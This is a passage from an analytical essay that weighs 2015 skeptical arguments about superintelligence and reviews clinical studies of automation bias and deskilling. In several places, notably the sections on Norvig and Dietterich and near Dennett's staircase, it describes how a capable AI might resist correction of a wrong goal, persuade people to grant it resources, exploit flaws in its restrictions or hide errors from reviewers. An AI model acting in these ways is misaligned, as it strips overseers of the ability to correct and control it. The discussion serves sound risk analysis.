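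But Brooks concludes that fears of runaway AI "are not even remotely well grounded", which is more than his argument supports. He reports that researchers were trying to give these programs a focus of attention and a consistent sense of space, and that nobody had any idea how hard this would be or how long it would take. He also recalls that many researchers had wrongly been sure that backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, had no future. So the essay has the same gap that Sotala found in Brooks's November post, in which Brooks took not knowing when such AI would arrive as a reason to think it was far off.

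The comparison with car engines and warp drives has a different fault. General intelligence already exists in human brains, but nobody has ever seen a warp drive. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch writes that no discernible principle would prevent an AI from becoming more intelligent than any person alive. Brooks would need such a principle to show that superintelligence is impossible, and he does not offer one. His examples make it likely, though, that nobody in 2015 was close to building a superintelligence.

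In a later interview, Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks discusses Amara's law, the adage that we tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law supports his complaint about hype, but it also gives reason not to treat hype as evidence about what AI will be like at the end of the century.

### Old algorithms on faster computers

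Bart Kosko, a professor of electrical engineering and law, thought admirers of the new programs overrated them. In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, Kosko (2015) says that machines only turn inputs into outputs. A calculator's square-root button turns 9 into 3, and a trained network turns a picture with your face in it into a 1 and a picture without it into a 0.

Kosko then looks at the two most popular algorithms of the time. One, k-means clustering, sorts data into groups by assigning each point to the nearest group center, moving each center to the middle of its points, and repeating. Programmers had used it since at least the 1960s. The other, backpropagation, adjusts a network in tiny steps until its answers match those of a teacher. It got its name in the 1980s but was at least a decade older. Kosko points out that both are special cases of a standard statistical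 method, which climbs a "hill" of probability and almost always reaches the top of the nearest hill, though not always the highest. He thinks the real advance has been in computing power, and that programs made of additions and multiplications are not likely to "suddenly wake up one day and take over the world."

Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not expect a program to become conscious. Kosko says that his algorithms involve no more thinking than "calculating some sums and then picking the biggest sum". The paperclip program does exactly this, and it is dangerous because its sums are about actions in the world, while the programs Kosko had in mind chose labels for pictures. That difference was real and reassuring in 2015, but it has nothing to do with whether a program only does arithmetic.

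Kosko's history may make the danger seem closer. Brooks thought that deep learning had needed new scientific ideas as well as faster computers, and nobody can schedule new ideas. If nearly all the progress came from faster computers, as Kosko believed, programs could keep improving without new ideas for as long as computers kept getting faster. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski gives a similar history in *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter* (2015), in which the learning algorithms dated from the 1980s, when computers could simulate only a few hundred model neurons. As his title suggests, he found this encouraging.

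Seth Lloyd writes in *Shallow Learning* that he had hoped deep learning would reveal something about truth, beauty and love, but was "rapidly disabused". "Deep" refers only to the network's many layers. He calls the method "informationally broad" but "conceptually shallow", because it uses vast amounts of data to learn things our brains already know, such as how to tell a scrawled 7 from a scrawled 5. He also recalls that the founders of AI promised robot maids in the 1950s, and that people eventually got a machine that vacuums at random and beeps when it is stuck under the couch.

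The handwriting example only partly supports the skeptics. Lloyd reports that when neural networks failed at reading digits in the 1980s, researchers correctly predicted that they would succeed with much larger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands. In 2015 nobody knew whether more computing power and data would also enable machines to plan.

The narrowness of the methods therefore shows at most that superintelligence was distant. Yudkowsky's answer to people who dismiss distant dangers applies here too, since he added that most of the value at stake in the future would depend on smarter-than-human AI, if and when someone built it, even if current algorithms were not clearly on track toward generality. It doesn't answer people who would rather spend the next ten years on a nearer problem. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* offers them a reason to start early. MIRI's researchers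 believed that designing a smarter-than-human system with the right goals takes theoretical work that designing one with the wrong goals does not. If they were right, people who put off that work until such machines were near would probably get the dangerous kind first.

### When growth levels off

In *Yes, But*, Neil Gershenfeld (2015) expected the whole debate to fade because he thought AI was then following the typical path of a disruptive technology. He describes such a technology as growing exponentially from a tiny base, so the first doublings seem unimportant. Later doublings look like a revolution and bring exaggerated hopes and warnings, although the growth rate has not changed. At about that time the technology usually meets its limits, and the exponential curve bends into an S-shape.

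The usual equation for an S-curve is

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

where *x* is the size of whatever is growing, *r* is its growth rate at the start, and *K* is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, growth runs at 99% of its starting rate when *x* is 10, at half when *x* is 500, and at 1% when *x* is 990. With a ceiling of 1,000,000, growth at *x* = 10 runs at 99.999% of its starting rate. An observer at that point could hardly tell the two curves apart, though one will end up a thousand times higher than the other.

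Gershenfeld's argument is about the shape of the curve, but the risk depends on where it levels off. If AI levelled off below human ability, superintelligence would not arise, but AI that levelled off far above us could still be dangerous. Nothing in his essay suggests that the ceiling is low. In a passage that MIRI excerpts, Bach wrote that the speed of the fastest birds did not turn out to be a limit for airplanes. The speed of airliners did level off, but at several times the speed of any bird in level flight.

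There is also little reason to expect progress to level off just as it passes human ability. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the argument, gives the example of Go. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who played with a heavy handicap. In March 2016 a program beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Brooks could fairly call this win another case of performance without competence.

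A curve can also flatten because a task is nearly finished. A speech program cannot get more than 100% of words right, so its accuracy has to level off even if progress on harder tasks continues. *Deep Learning* quotes François Chollet of Google, who said in December 2017 that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory", but programs had already made great gains on both.

Lanier had made a related point two months before the collection, when he called it absurd for people to expect to reach a goal soon just because they are accelerating, when they don't know how far away it is. This is a good objection to forecasts like Kurzweil's, but it applies equally to the view that progress will stop before reaching the goal.

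Growth that levels off would give people more time to notice mistakes, but the case for worrying about AI does not depend on an abrupt explosion. In an essay about AI and future suffering, the Center on Long-Term Risk replies to Bostrom's arguments for a very fast takeoff and leans toward a slower one, but still treats AI policy as very important. Gershenfeld thought it prudent to ask whether AI was dangerous, as with any technology. He objected to simple yes-or-no answers and said that safety had depended on the details with steam trains, gunpowder and nuclear power.

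### What intelligence can't do

Norvig (2015), in *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, quotes Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion and complains that it "fetishizes 'intelligence' as a monolithic superpower." He writes that the smartest people are not always the most successful, and that governments do not always adopt the wisest policies. He had spent an hour reading the news about the Middle East and thinking without finding a solution, and he was pretty sure that a machine with a human-quality mind running a thousand times faster would have failed too.

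A machine that thought a thousand times faster than Norvig would do a thousand hours of thinking in one hour, or about half a year of full-time work. He is probably right that it would still fail to resolve the conflicts in the Middle East. People have already thought about them for much longer than that, and any solution needs the agreement of millions of people who want incompatible things, which thinking alone can't produce.

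Norvig's example is making peace in a region, which requires satisfying nearly everyone involved. A machine with the wrong goals, such as the paperclip program, would not need anyone's agreement, and making a region's conflicts worse, or profiting from them, is far easier than ending them. His example shows that superintelligence might disappoint people who expect it to solve all our problems, but not that it would be too weak to harm us.

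Norvig also leaves out Good's definition of such a machine, which MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes along with the prediction. The definition covers every intellectual activity, including persuasion and political judgment, so Good did not have to assume that intelligence is a single power. Norvig could still ask whether anyone will ever build a machine that meets such a demanding definition, or whether a machine that became better at designing machines would also gain the other skills.

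Norvig's other argument is that no amount of cleverness can overcome some problems, because the computing needed to solve them grows too quickly. Suppose a scheduling problem takes twice as long to solve with each job added. A machine that made itself a million times faster could handle only 20 more jobs in the same time, say 70 instead of 50, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

These limits are real, but they apply to people too, and an AI could outdo us just by finding better approximate answers than we do. A delivery company, for example, can beat a competitor with a shorter route even if it isn't the shortest possible. The limits do matter for the intelligence explosion itself, because if designing better machines is one of these problems, each improvement could be much harder to find than the one before. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would then rise faster than optimization power,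 and growth would slow.

Norvig accepted that a system that picks the actions with the best expected outcomes will go wrong if people describe the wrong desires, which is close to the value-loading problem. But he denied that this was special to AI. His example was the US Constitution, whose framers made an error in specifying what people wanted, and "correcting that error with the 13th amendment cost over 600,000 lives." The amendment abolished slavery, and the deaths were those of the Civil War. He used the example to show that the problem is old, but it also shows how deadly it can be to correct a bad specification when someone powerful benefits from it. A capable machine with the wrong goal would have a strong reason to resist correction. Norvig's most serious concern about AI was unemployment, because machines might displace workers within years, while earlier changes of this sort had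 taken generations.

### Many problems or one?

Tomaso Poggio, who directed the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at MIT, also denied that intelligence is one thing. In *"Turing+" Questions*, Poggio (2015) observes that recognizing what is in a picture and recognizing who is in it seem similar but involve rather different parts of the visual cortex. He compares "intelligence" to "life" in the early twentieth century, when popular science journals wrote about "the problem of life" as if it had one solution. Biology turned out to have many great problems, and he thinks the study of intelligence will likewise bring "not one but many Nobel prizes". Because the problems are rather independent, he sees little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman machine.

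*Is Research in Intelligence an Existential Risk?* (Poggio, 2014) argues that a single genius is highly unlikely to make breakthroughs on all the problems at the same time, a step the essay skips. This is plausible, and it makes it unlikely that one inventor would create a superhuman mind overnight, as in a film.

The breakthroughs don't have to come at the same time, however, because researchers keep the solutions they have found. Suppose a machine needs ten separate abilities to do AI research on its own, and gains one every five years. For 45 years it would be an increasingly useful assistant. In the fiftieth year it would gain the last ability and could begin improving itself. The breakthroughs would be gradual and independent, but the change in what the machine could do would still be sudden.

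Kevin Kelly later made a version of Poggio's argument using animals. Kelly (2017) writes that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, so squirrels exceed us in that type of cognition and fall short in others. This is a good reason not to rank all minds on a single scale, with squirrels below us and superintelligence above. But people still control what happens to squirrels' forests, because we exceed squirrels in the abilities that matter for control. A machine could likewise have power over us while being worse than us at many things.

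The comparison with life also supports Poggio less than it seems to. Biologists did find many separate problems, but they also found that nearly all living things store their instructions in DNA and read them with almost the same code. Intelligence could have shared machinery like that. A note from CBMM, Poggio's own center, describes deep networks doing "more and more of everything quite well" and raises the possibility that they are the basic building block of brain-like intelligence. If so, one method could solve many of Poggio's problems, and they would not be independent.

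Poggio still thought it better to err on the side of caution. He suggested that an independent international organization might need to monitor the technologies of intelligence constantly, because together they could pose a greater risk than the sum of their individual risks.

### Could engineers stop an explosion?

Dietterich accepted more of the case for risk than the other doubters. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, as if researchers were piling up a substance called "Smartonium" that would go off once there was enough of it in one place. He argues that an explosion would not happen by accident. It would need a very specific kind of system, which repeats four steps:

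1. It does experiments on the world. Otherwise it could not get beyond existing human knowledge, except in a few fields such as mathematics where pure reasoning is enough.
2. Its experiments discover new simplifying structures, which allow it to avoid the exponential cost of hard problems.
3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms that exploit those structures.
4. It gives these new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can carry out all four steps themselves and produce more powerful "offspring".

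The second step concerns Norvig's point about intractable problems. Suppose a driver has to visit 30 houses. There are about 10³² possible orders, far too many to check. If all the houses are on one road, though, that simplifying structure lets the driver go from one end to the other without comparing orders. An explosion requires the system to keep finding shortcuts like this, each making the next machine better. Dietterich doesn't assume the shortcuts will run out, since few computer scientists or electrical engineers would claim that their research has reached its limits.

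He thought the first and third steps were clearly feasible, since automated scientists already existed in some form and programs had designed algorithms. He thought only the fourth step was dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it. The first three could bring great benefits. He expected nearly all the offspring in the fourth step to fail, as new devices usually do, but with enough reproduction and variation he could not rule out an intelligence explosion.

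So he proposes to control the fourth step. He considers regulating the third, as some people had proposed for synthetic biology, but thinks the rules would be hard to enforce. He argues that limiting a new device's resources is easy because engineers do it every day when they test things. He mentions the objection that a "devious" system could persuade people to give it more resources, and says this makes great science fiction.

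This is the most useful of the skeptical arguments because it identifies something people could do. The argument is only that people can control whether an intelligence explosion happens, not that superintelligence is impossible, distant or weak. It is harder to say whether they would exercise that control.

Engineers can easily limit the programs they test because those programs don't try to get around the limits. A system able to discover new science and design new computers would be much better at finding a flaw in its restrictions, and Omohundro had argued that it would have reasons to look for one. Besides persuading people, it might exploit a software bug or propose a design that does more than its human reviewers realize. Dietterich wants people to understand new designs before devoting large resources to them, which partly covers this last case, but that will take longer as the designs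 improve.

The limits also have to work many times. Daniel Dewey, an Oxford researcher, described a different route to disaster in slides titled *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014). People accidentally misuse a system with very powerful planning abilities, and it improves itself and acquires resources because doing so helps with the task they gave it. Dewey thought such an accident becomes likely over many uses. If each use had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending this way, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand uses would be about 63%. Dietterich's fourth step would then happen as a side effect of some other job, without anyone deciding to allow it.

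Competition is probably the most serious difficulty for Dietterich's plan, which works only if every laboratory limits its own system. Koch expected competition among governments and companies to push their engineers to design ever smarter machines, probably including machines that reprogram their own code. A company that checks every new design by hand will fall behind one that lets its system approve its own designs. Dietterich thought rules on the third step would be hard to enforce, but he did not explain why limits on the fourth would be easier to enforce on an unwilling competitor.

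## Were mindless machines the greater danger?

Brooks and Kosko took comfort from how little the programs of 2015 understood. The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed that the programs understood very little, but he thought that was the danger. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) warns that people are handing important decisions to machines that cannot think, and that alarm about superintelligence distracts them from this problem.

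He makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. Overreliance means trusting a machine with decisions beyond its competence, or losing one's own skill by depending on it. It may be a serious danger whether or not superintelligence is one, but that may not be a reason to neglect superintelligence.

### From calculators to doctors

Dennett begins by comparing the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses its creators and takes over the world, to an urban legend. Urban legends combine a little scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder, such as the claim that you will die if you sneeze, belch and fart all at once. He writes that after decades of AI hype you might expect people to treat the singularity as a joke, but its famous converts have made it hard to dismiss.

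The comparison may explain why the story spread, but true stories can spread for the same reasons. Dennett does not say that a takeover is impossible. He raises the obvious reply to his joke himself, that it would be prudent to start planning now whether the event is ten, a hundred or a thousand years away, and he doesn't dispute it. But he thinks another danger is more pressing. After centuries of work, people understand nature well enough to control much of what happens to them, and he thinks we are about to give that control to "artificial agents that can't think". This would not require faster computers or new theory.

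Dennett describes the process as a staircase on which each step makes sense. On the lowest steps, it would be foolish to do long sums by hand when you have a calculator, or to memorize train timetables when your phone has them. A GPS system isn't conscious, but it keeps track of where you are better than you do. Higher up, doctors depend on diagnostic systems. Dennett argues that if the technology behind IBM's Watson turned out to diagnose better than human experts, doctors would be morally obliged to use it, and a doctor who defied it would be inviting a malpractice suit. He sees no field that is clearly exempt, and imagines law and even science done by hand surviving as niche pursuits, like artisanal pottery.

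The medical step shows why the process is hard to resist. Suppose a system makes the right diagnosis in 95 cases out of 100, and a doctor working alone in 85. If she always follows the system, 95 patients get the right diagnosis. If she overrules it ten times, correcting three mistakes and making seven new ones, 91 do. So she should follow it, as long as her patients resemble the ones its developers tested it on. If the hospital begins to admit a different sort of patient and the system's accuracy drops to 60 in 100, she may not notice after years of following it.

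Watson itself was much worse at diagnosing cancer than at winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, according to EconTalk's *Gerd Gigerenzer on How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*. But Dennett said only what would follow if such a system worked.

Dennett thinks the public misunderstands these systems. Early researchers separated artificial intelligence, which was engineering and could use any method that worked, from cognitive simulation, which was psychology done with computer models. A simulation that made recognizably human mistakes was a success. Most people no longer know of the distinction, so when a program does something impressive they imagine a mind like ours inside it. Dennett thinks the new programs are powerful because they lack a human mind's worries, loyalties and distractions. He complains that people attribute human understanding to machines and so trust them too much, while Pinker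 complained that people attribute human ambition to machines, which leads them to trust machines too little.

Dennett sees nothing wrong with leaving the drudgery of thought to machines, as long as we don't delude ourselves about what they understand or let our own skills waste away. He thinks it is very hard to keep a useful assistant's limits in mind, as people found with Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program. We will be tempted to ask such systems for things their designers never planned, and to believe the answers. And if we let our skills go, we will be helpless when the machines stop. He thinks a collapse of the Internet, for example, could lead us to destroy society in a few days, but he offers nothing to support that estimate.

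A person can meet one condition and fail the other. A driver may know that her GPS understands nothing and still be unable to read a map, and a skilled diagnostician may trust a program too much.

The essay's conclusion, about "basically clueless machines" with authority beyond their competence, is hard to reconcile with the diagnostic system, which Dennett supposes is more competent than any doctor. A second copy of the essay, Edge's *The Singularity*, better describes the machines as clueless "in almost all regards", since the system is excellent at one task but can't detect when a case belongs to another.

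### Other warnings about ordinary machines

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan describe this weakness in more detail in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (2015). They point out that programmers understand each step a program takes, but that billions of steps produce behavior nobody could foresee from the code. Their main example is a program that assesses loan applications. After training on millions of small applications that all have the same form, it chooses better than people would. If the bank then gives it the histories of a few thousand complex businesses, it soon does badly, because it needs a huge number of similar cases. It is hard to describe which cases the program handles well, and a bank can easily go beyond them.

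Even inside that zone, nobody can answer some simple questions. A rejected loan applicant asks what she should change next year. An executive asks whether a program that does well in Britain will do well in Brazil. A data scientist asks what further information would help the program. The information a human lender would want may not help, because the program already beats human lenders without thinking as they do.

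Kleinberg and Mullainathan hope researchers will build algorithms their makers can understand, or that people will at least learn when to trust them. But people need feedback to learn this, and it is often missing. A bank finds out whether the customers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the ones it rejected would have.

The writer Nicholas Carr, who also posted his answer on his blog, Rough Type (2015), thinks the trouble starts when computers replace people instead of helping them. His example is the Knight Capital failure, which Muehlhauser had also used. On the morning of 1 August 2012 the firm switched on a new trading program with a hidden bug. In the 45 minutes its programmers took to find and fix the problem, the program made more than four million deals, about 1,500 a second, including $7 billion in mistaken trades. Carr expects machines to keep doing "the bidding of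 their human programmers", but Knight's program nearly bankrupted the firm by following its code. Yudkowsky's smile program has a more dangerous version of the same gap between what people specify and what they intend.

Carr compares the present with the nineteenth century, when industry outgrew people's ability to keep track of it and trains crashed as a result. Data processing, beginning with devices such as Herman Hollerith's punch-card tabulator, brought industry back under control, but now we can't control data processing itself. The comparison is more hopeful than Carr suggests, since the earlier crisis ended when people invented better tools for oversight.

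His essay says little about lost skill, but his book *The Glass Cage* covers it. In a review of the book, Alan Jacobs describes pilots who can see that they are flying too low and still defer to the autopilot, and others who take over in an emergency and decide badly because they are out of practice. Between them, these pilots fail both of Dennett's conditions.

The computer scientist Ross Anderson worried about machines that work well on someone else's behalf. In Edge's *He Who Pays The AI, Calls The Tune*, he expects people to use AI to extend their senses, for example with glasses that show a policeman which passers-by have a history of violence. He asks whether the passers-by will be able to see the complaints against the policeman. He also expects governments and advertisers to influence what such devices show us, as China already censors search results. Dennett's conditions don't help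 here, because even a user with good eyesight who didn't overestimate the software would still see whatever advertisers had paid the company to show.

Harari (2015), in *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines*, doubts that we should fear a world run by thinking machines, and worries more about people who apply rules without common sense. He mentions schools that need a parent's consent to give a teenager an aspirin, and a textbook whose conversion to metric units changed a view of "approximately 100 miles" to "approximately 160.934 km". Harari thinks the gap between human and machine thinking can close because people think more like machines, as well as because machines think more like people. His examples show that people sometimes behave this way, but not that the habit is growing or that computers cause it. He notes that religious extremists have always reasoned strictly from absurd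 premises.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer took nearly the opposite view from Dennett. In *Robodoctors Could Provide Better Psychology, Not Just Technology*, Gigerenzer (2015) reports that 70 to 80 percent of physicians do not understand health statistics. More than 90 percent of American doctors admit that fear of lawsuits leads them to recommend tests or treatments they would not recommend to their own families. Ten million American women have had cervical smear tests although they no longer had a cervix. A robot doctor that understood statistics, did not fear lawsuits and gained nothing from extra tests could do better.

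This is a fair correction, since human doctors can also have authority beyond their competence. Gigerenzer foresees the objection that clinics would program the robots to maximize profit. He answers that patients trust a human doctor blindly, but may begin to think for themselves after shaking a robot's icy hand. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment that provides some evidence against this. Physicians received the same wrong advice, some believing that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice harmed both groups' diagnoses about equally, though the subjects were doctors, not patients.

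### What researchers have measured

In breast screening, the step Dennett described seems to have been worth taking. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or, as usual, by two people. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support, but the trial did not measure deaths.

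Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which becomes a problem when the machine is wrong. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

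AI systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes than that, and the harm depends on how many they make. If we apply the figures for very experienced readers, 12 wrong suggestions in 40 would lower their average from about 82% to 71%, while one in 100 would lower it by less than half a point. But when errors are rare, readers also get less practice at catching them.

Readers can also make mistakes when an AI misses something. In a smaller experiment, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases that the researchers had loaded with AI errors. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI.

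Kleinberg and Mullainathan had asked how anyone would know that a machine was operating outside the conditions it could handle. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could easily have discovered these error rates.

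The evidence on lost skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had begun to use AI to point out possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients might explain part of the drop. The Decoder reports that experts responded by calling for regular practice without AI, among other safeguards.

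A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
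|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first period and the last in either group. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

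The studies' designs may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI.

The results are also closer than they look. Both teams reported an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and lower numbers mean fewer findings. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors it was 0.93, with a margin from 0.76 to 1.12. A true value of 0.8 would fit both and would mean a drop from 28% to about 24%. The comparison is rough because the Polish team counted adenomas, while the Norwegian team counted polyps whose size the doctors had judged by eye.

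Two other studies found no harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after their hospital introduced AI, though the doctors may have been improving anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors, a very small sample, and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations.

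Some loss of skill could be acceptable in exchange for better results. In a trial with 685 patients, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If AI adds 14 points when it is on and lost practice takes away 6 points when it is off, patients as a group benefit as long as doctors use it in at least three examinations out of ten. But these figures come from different studies, and the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so doctors like them would have no benefit to offset any loss of skill.

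Chatbots raise a different problem because they offer conclusions, not just marks on a picture. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use the language model GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it were failing to benefit from good advice.

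In another trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI could consult a chatbot about six cases. The researchers had put serious errors into the chatbot's advice to some of them on three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them from bad advice.

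Sánchez suggests that the contrast with screening arises because a doctor can check a marked polyp by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation. Both chatbot trials bear on Dennett's first condition, knowing when to trust the machine. They don't address his second condition or show whether people reason worse on their own after months of using a chatbot, because the physicians tested had one in front of them.

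### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Dennett was therefore right that people trust machines when they shouldn't, and may have been right about lost skill. Neither point shows that attention to superintelligence does any harm. Other contributors ranked the two worries by urgency. Kleinberg and Mullainathan wrote that we may eventually need to worry about all-powerful machines, but that "first" we need to worry about decisions that machines lack the intelligence to make. Carr wrote that the risks of AI do not lie in a dystopian future but "are here now."

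The alarm is a distraction only if people who hear it pay less attention to overreliance than they otherwise would, and Dennett gives no evidence that they do. Researchers could test the claim by randomly assigning people to read an article about human extinction or one about something else, then asking how much they worry about medical software. The result could go either way, because reading about extinction might make people more suspicious of the software that reads their scans.

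The collection is weak evidence against the claim that alarm about superintelligence drew attention away from everyday dangers. Several contributors wrote about loans, trading and surveillance even though Brockman's prompt on Edge didn't mention everyday dangers. Harris and Omohundro, who feared superintelligence, also wrote about unemployment and automated weapons. But Brockman had invited people who already had these interests. The medical trials are similar evidence, since researchers carried them out while the alarm continued, but we can't know how many more trials there would have been without it.

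Dennett may be right about attention in news and politics, where front pages and legislators' time are scarce. He is less likely to be right about research, because the two problems need different people. Bostrom wanted mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, while the colonoscopy studies needed doctors.

Even where the two worries compete, the less pressing one should still get some attention, though less than the other. Suppose a foundation has a hundred grants to give, and overreliance is the more urgent problem. After 95 grants for overreliance, another will probably add little, and a first grant for work on superintelligence may do more good. To justify giving nothing, Dennett would have to show that a takeover is extremely unlikely or that early work on the problem would be useless. He doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is.

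People who worry about superintelligence are also concerned about handing over authority. In passages that MIRI excerpts, Bongard warns about giving machines leeway and Dietterich about giving them autonomy. Dennett's staircase describes how people might come to grant both. A machine would not have to seize control if people had already given it up in sensible steps. Having lost skills, they would find it hard to go back. Engineers who had stopped designing things themselves, for example, would struggle to review a machine's designs, which Dietterich wanted them to do.

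But Dennett's conditions would not be enough against a machine like the paperclip program. They guard against giving a machine more authority than its competence deserves, and this program is very competent. Its owners could know exactly what it can do, keep up their own skills, find no mistakes in its work, and put it in charge of a second factory, yet still have misjudged its goal. The trained physicians went wrong because of errors that researchers had put into a chatbot's advice. A program that could predict what its owners would check could hide its errors much better.

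## Does a machine have to be conscious to be dangerous?

Dennett thought a machine could do great harm without understanding anything. Other contributors argued that we need not fear computers because they have no inner life. Here, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is when a person feels a toothache.

Contributors brought up consciousness for different reasons. Some defined thinking as requiring it, so that an unconscious machine would not think however well it performed. Others held that a machine must be conscious to have goals, and so to be a threat. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked whether a machine might suffer, which would matter for the machine's own sake. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. A person who is sure that no computer will ever feel anything,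 for instance, could still expect one to do a lot of damage.

### What counts as thinking

Gelernter (2015) argues in *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?* that no computer can output a french fry, because a french fry is a potato in a certain physical state and computers produce only information. He argues that happiness is likewise a physical state of a person, so it can't be computed either. He pictures the mind as a spectrum from thinking about things, when we are most alert, to pure feeling, when we dream. In his view, the mind responds to its surroundings by experiencing them, much as litmus paper responds to acid by changing color. (He says it turns blue, but acid turns litmus red.) Computers can imitate part of the thinking end but nothing at the feeling end, so he concludes that they will never think.

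The french fries example shows that describing frying is not the same as frying. But a machine that goes through the steps of addition really does add. Gelernter assumes that feeling is like frying, while people who believe machines can be conscious think it is more like adding, so the example doesn't show who is right.

He doesn't discuss danger, and his argument could not rule it out. He acknowledges in an aside that computers can make the machines attached to them move physical things, but he credits the attached machines, since "Robots can fly but computers can't." A robot controlled by a computer can injure people whichever machine gets the credit.

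Krause, the software designer who found the takeover scenario laughable, also distinguishes between juggling symbols and grasping what they mean. He compares AI to a kiss through a pane of glass, which looks like the real thing from a distance. He is willing to grant machines all of Shakespeare's skill with words, and he expects anything that people can approach step by step to arrive sooner than many think. However, he doubts that enough complexity would make a machine aware. He finds it unreasonable to add up a computer's operations per second until "out pops a thinking machine", though he admits that nobody has data either way.

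Krause's position on awareness is sensible, but his dismissal of a takeover doesn't follow from it. He says the scenario disregards "basic physics, logic and common sense" but doesn't name a law of physics that it breaks. His concessions make a takeover harder to dismiss, because a machine that could do everything Shakespeare did with words could presumably persuade people, whether or not it understood what it was saying.

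The definition of thinking is partly a matter of choice. Hannay (2015), in *Don't Just Think, Feel*, notes that if thinking means gathering, processing and acting on information, silicon thinking machines have already overrun the planet, from thermostats to telephones. That definition leaves open whether a thermostat has an inner life, but it is more relevant to danger, because a machine affects us through what it does.

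### From no consciousness to no threat

The most detailed argument that unconscious machines can't turn on us comes from the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch. *Nano-Intentionality* (Fitch, 2015) starts with living cells' ability to respond to events by rearranging their molecules and changing their form. An amoeba does this when it engulfs a bacterium, a muscle cell when it adds protein after a jog, and a neuron when it grows new branches. Silicon chips can't do this because they are engraved and rigid.

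Neurons change their form and chips do not, and Fitch uses this difference to answer the old philosophical question of how a thought can be about something outside the head. In our bodies, a desire makes a muscle move, the movement changes what we perceive, and our perceptions change the form of the neurons that produce the next desire. He thinks a rigid chip cannot complete this loop even in principle, so its symbols mean something only when a person interprets them, and any intelligence it has comes from its makers. He therefore has "no fear of an AI uprising", but he does fear that people will hand responsibility to computers that neither know nor care what they are computing about, until several minor bugs bring down a whole network.

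The philosopher John Searle had reached a similar conclusion in his review of Bostrom's book. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as saying that superintelligent computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so they won't rise up and kill us by themselves. Bishop, a British computer scientist who also relies on Searle, asks why a robot that can't form its own goals would set out to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had programmed it to.

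We can write the argument these three share as follows:

1. A machine could threaten us by itself only if it had goals of its own.
2. Only a conscious being, or one whose thoughts have real meaning for it, has goals of its own.
3. Computers are not conscious, and their symbols have no meaning for them.
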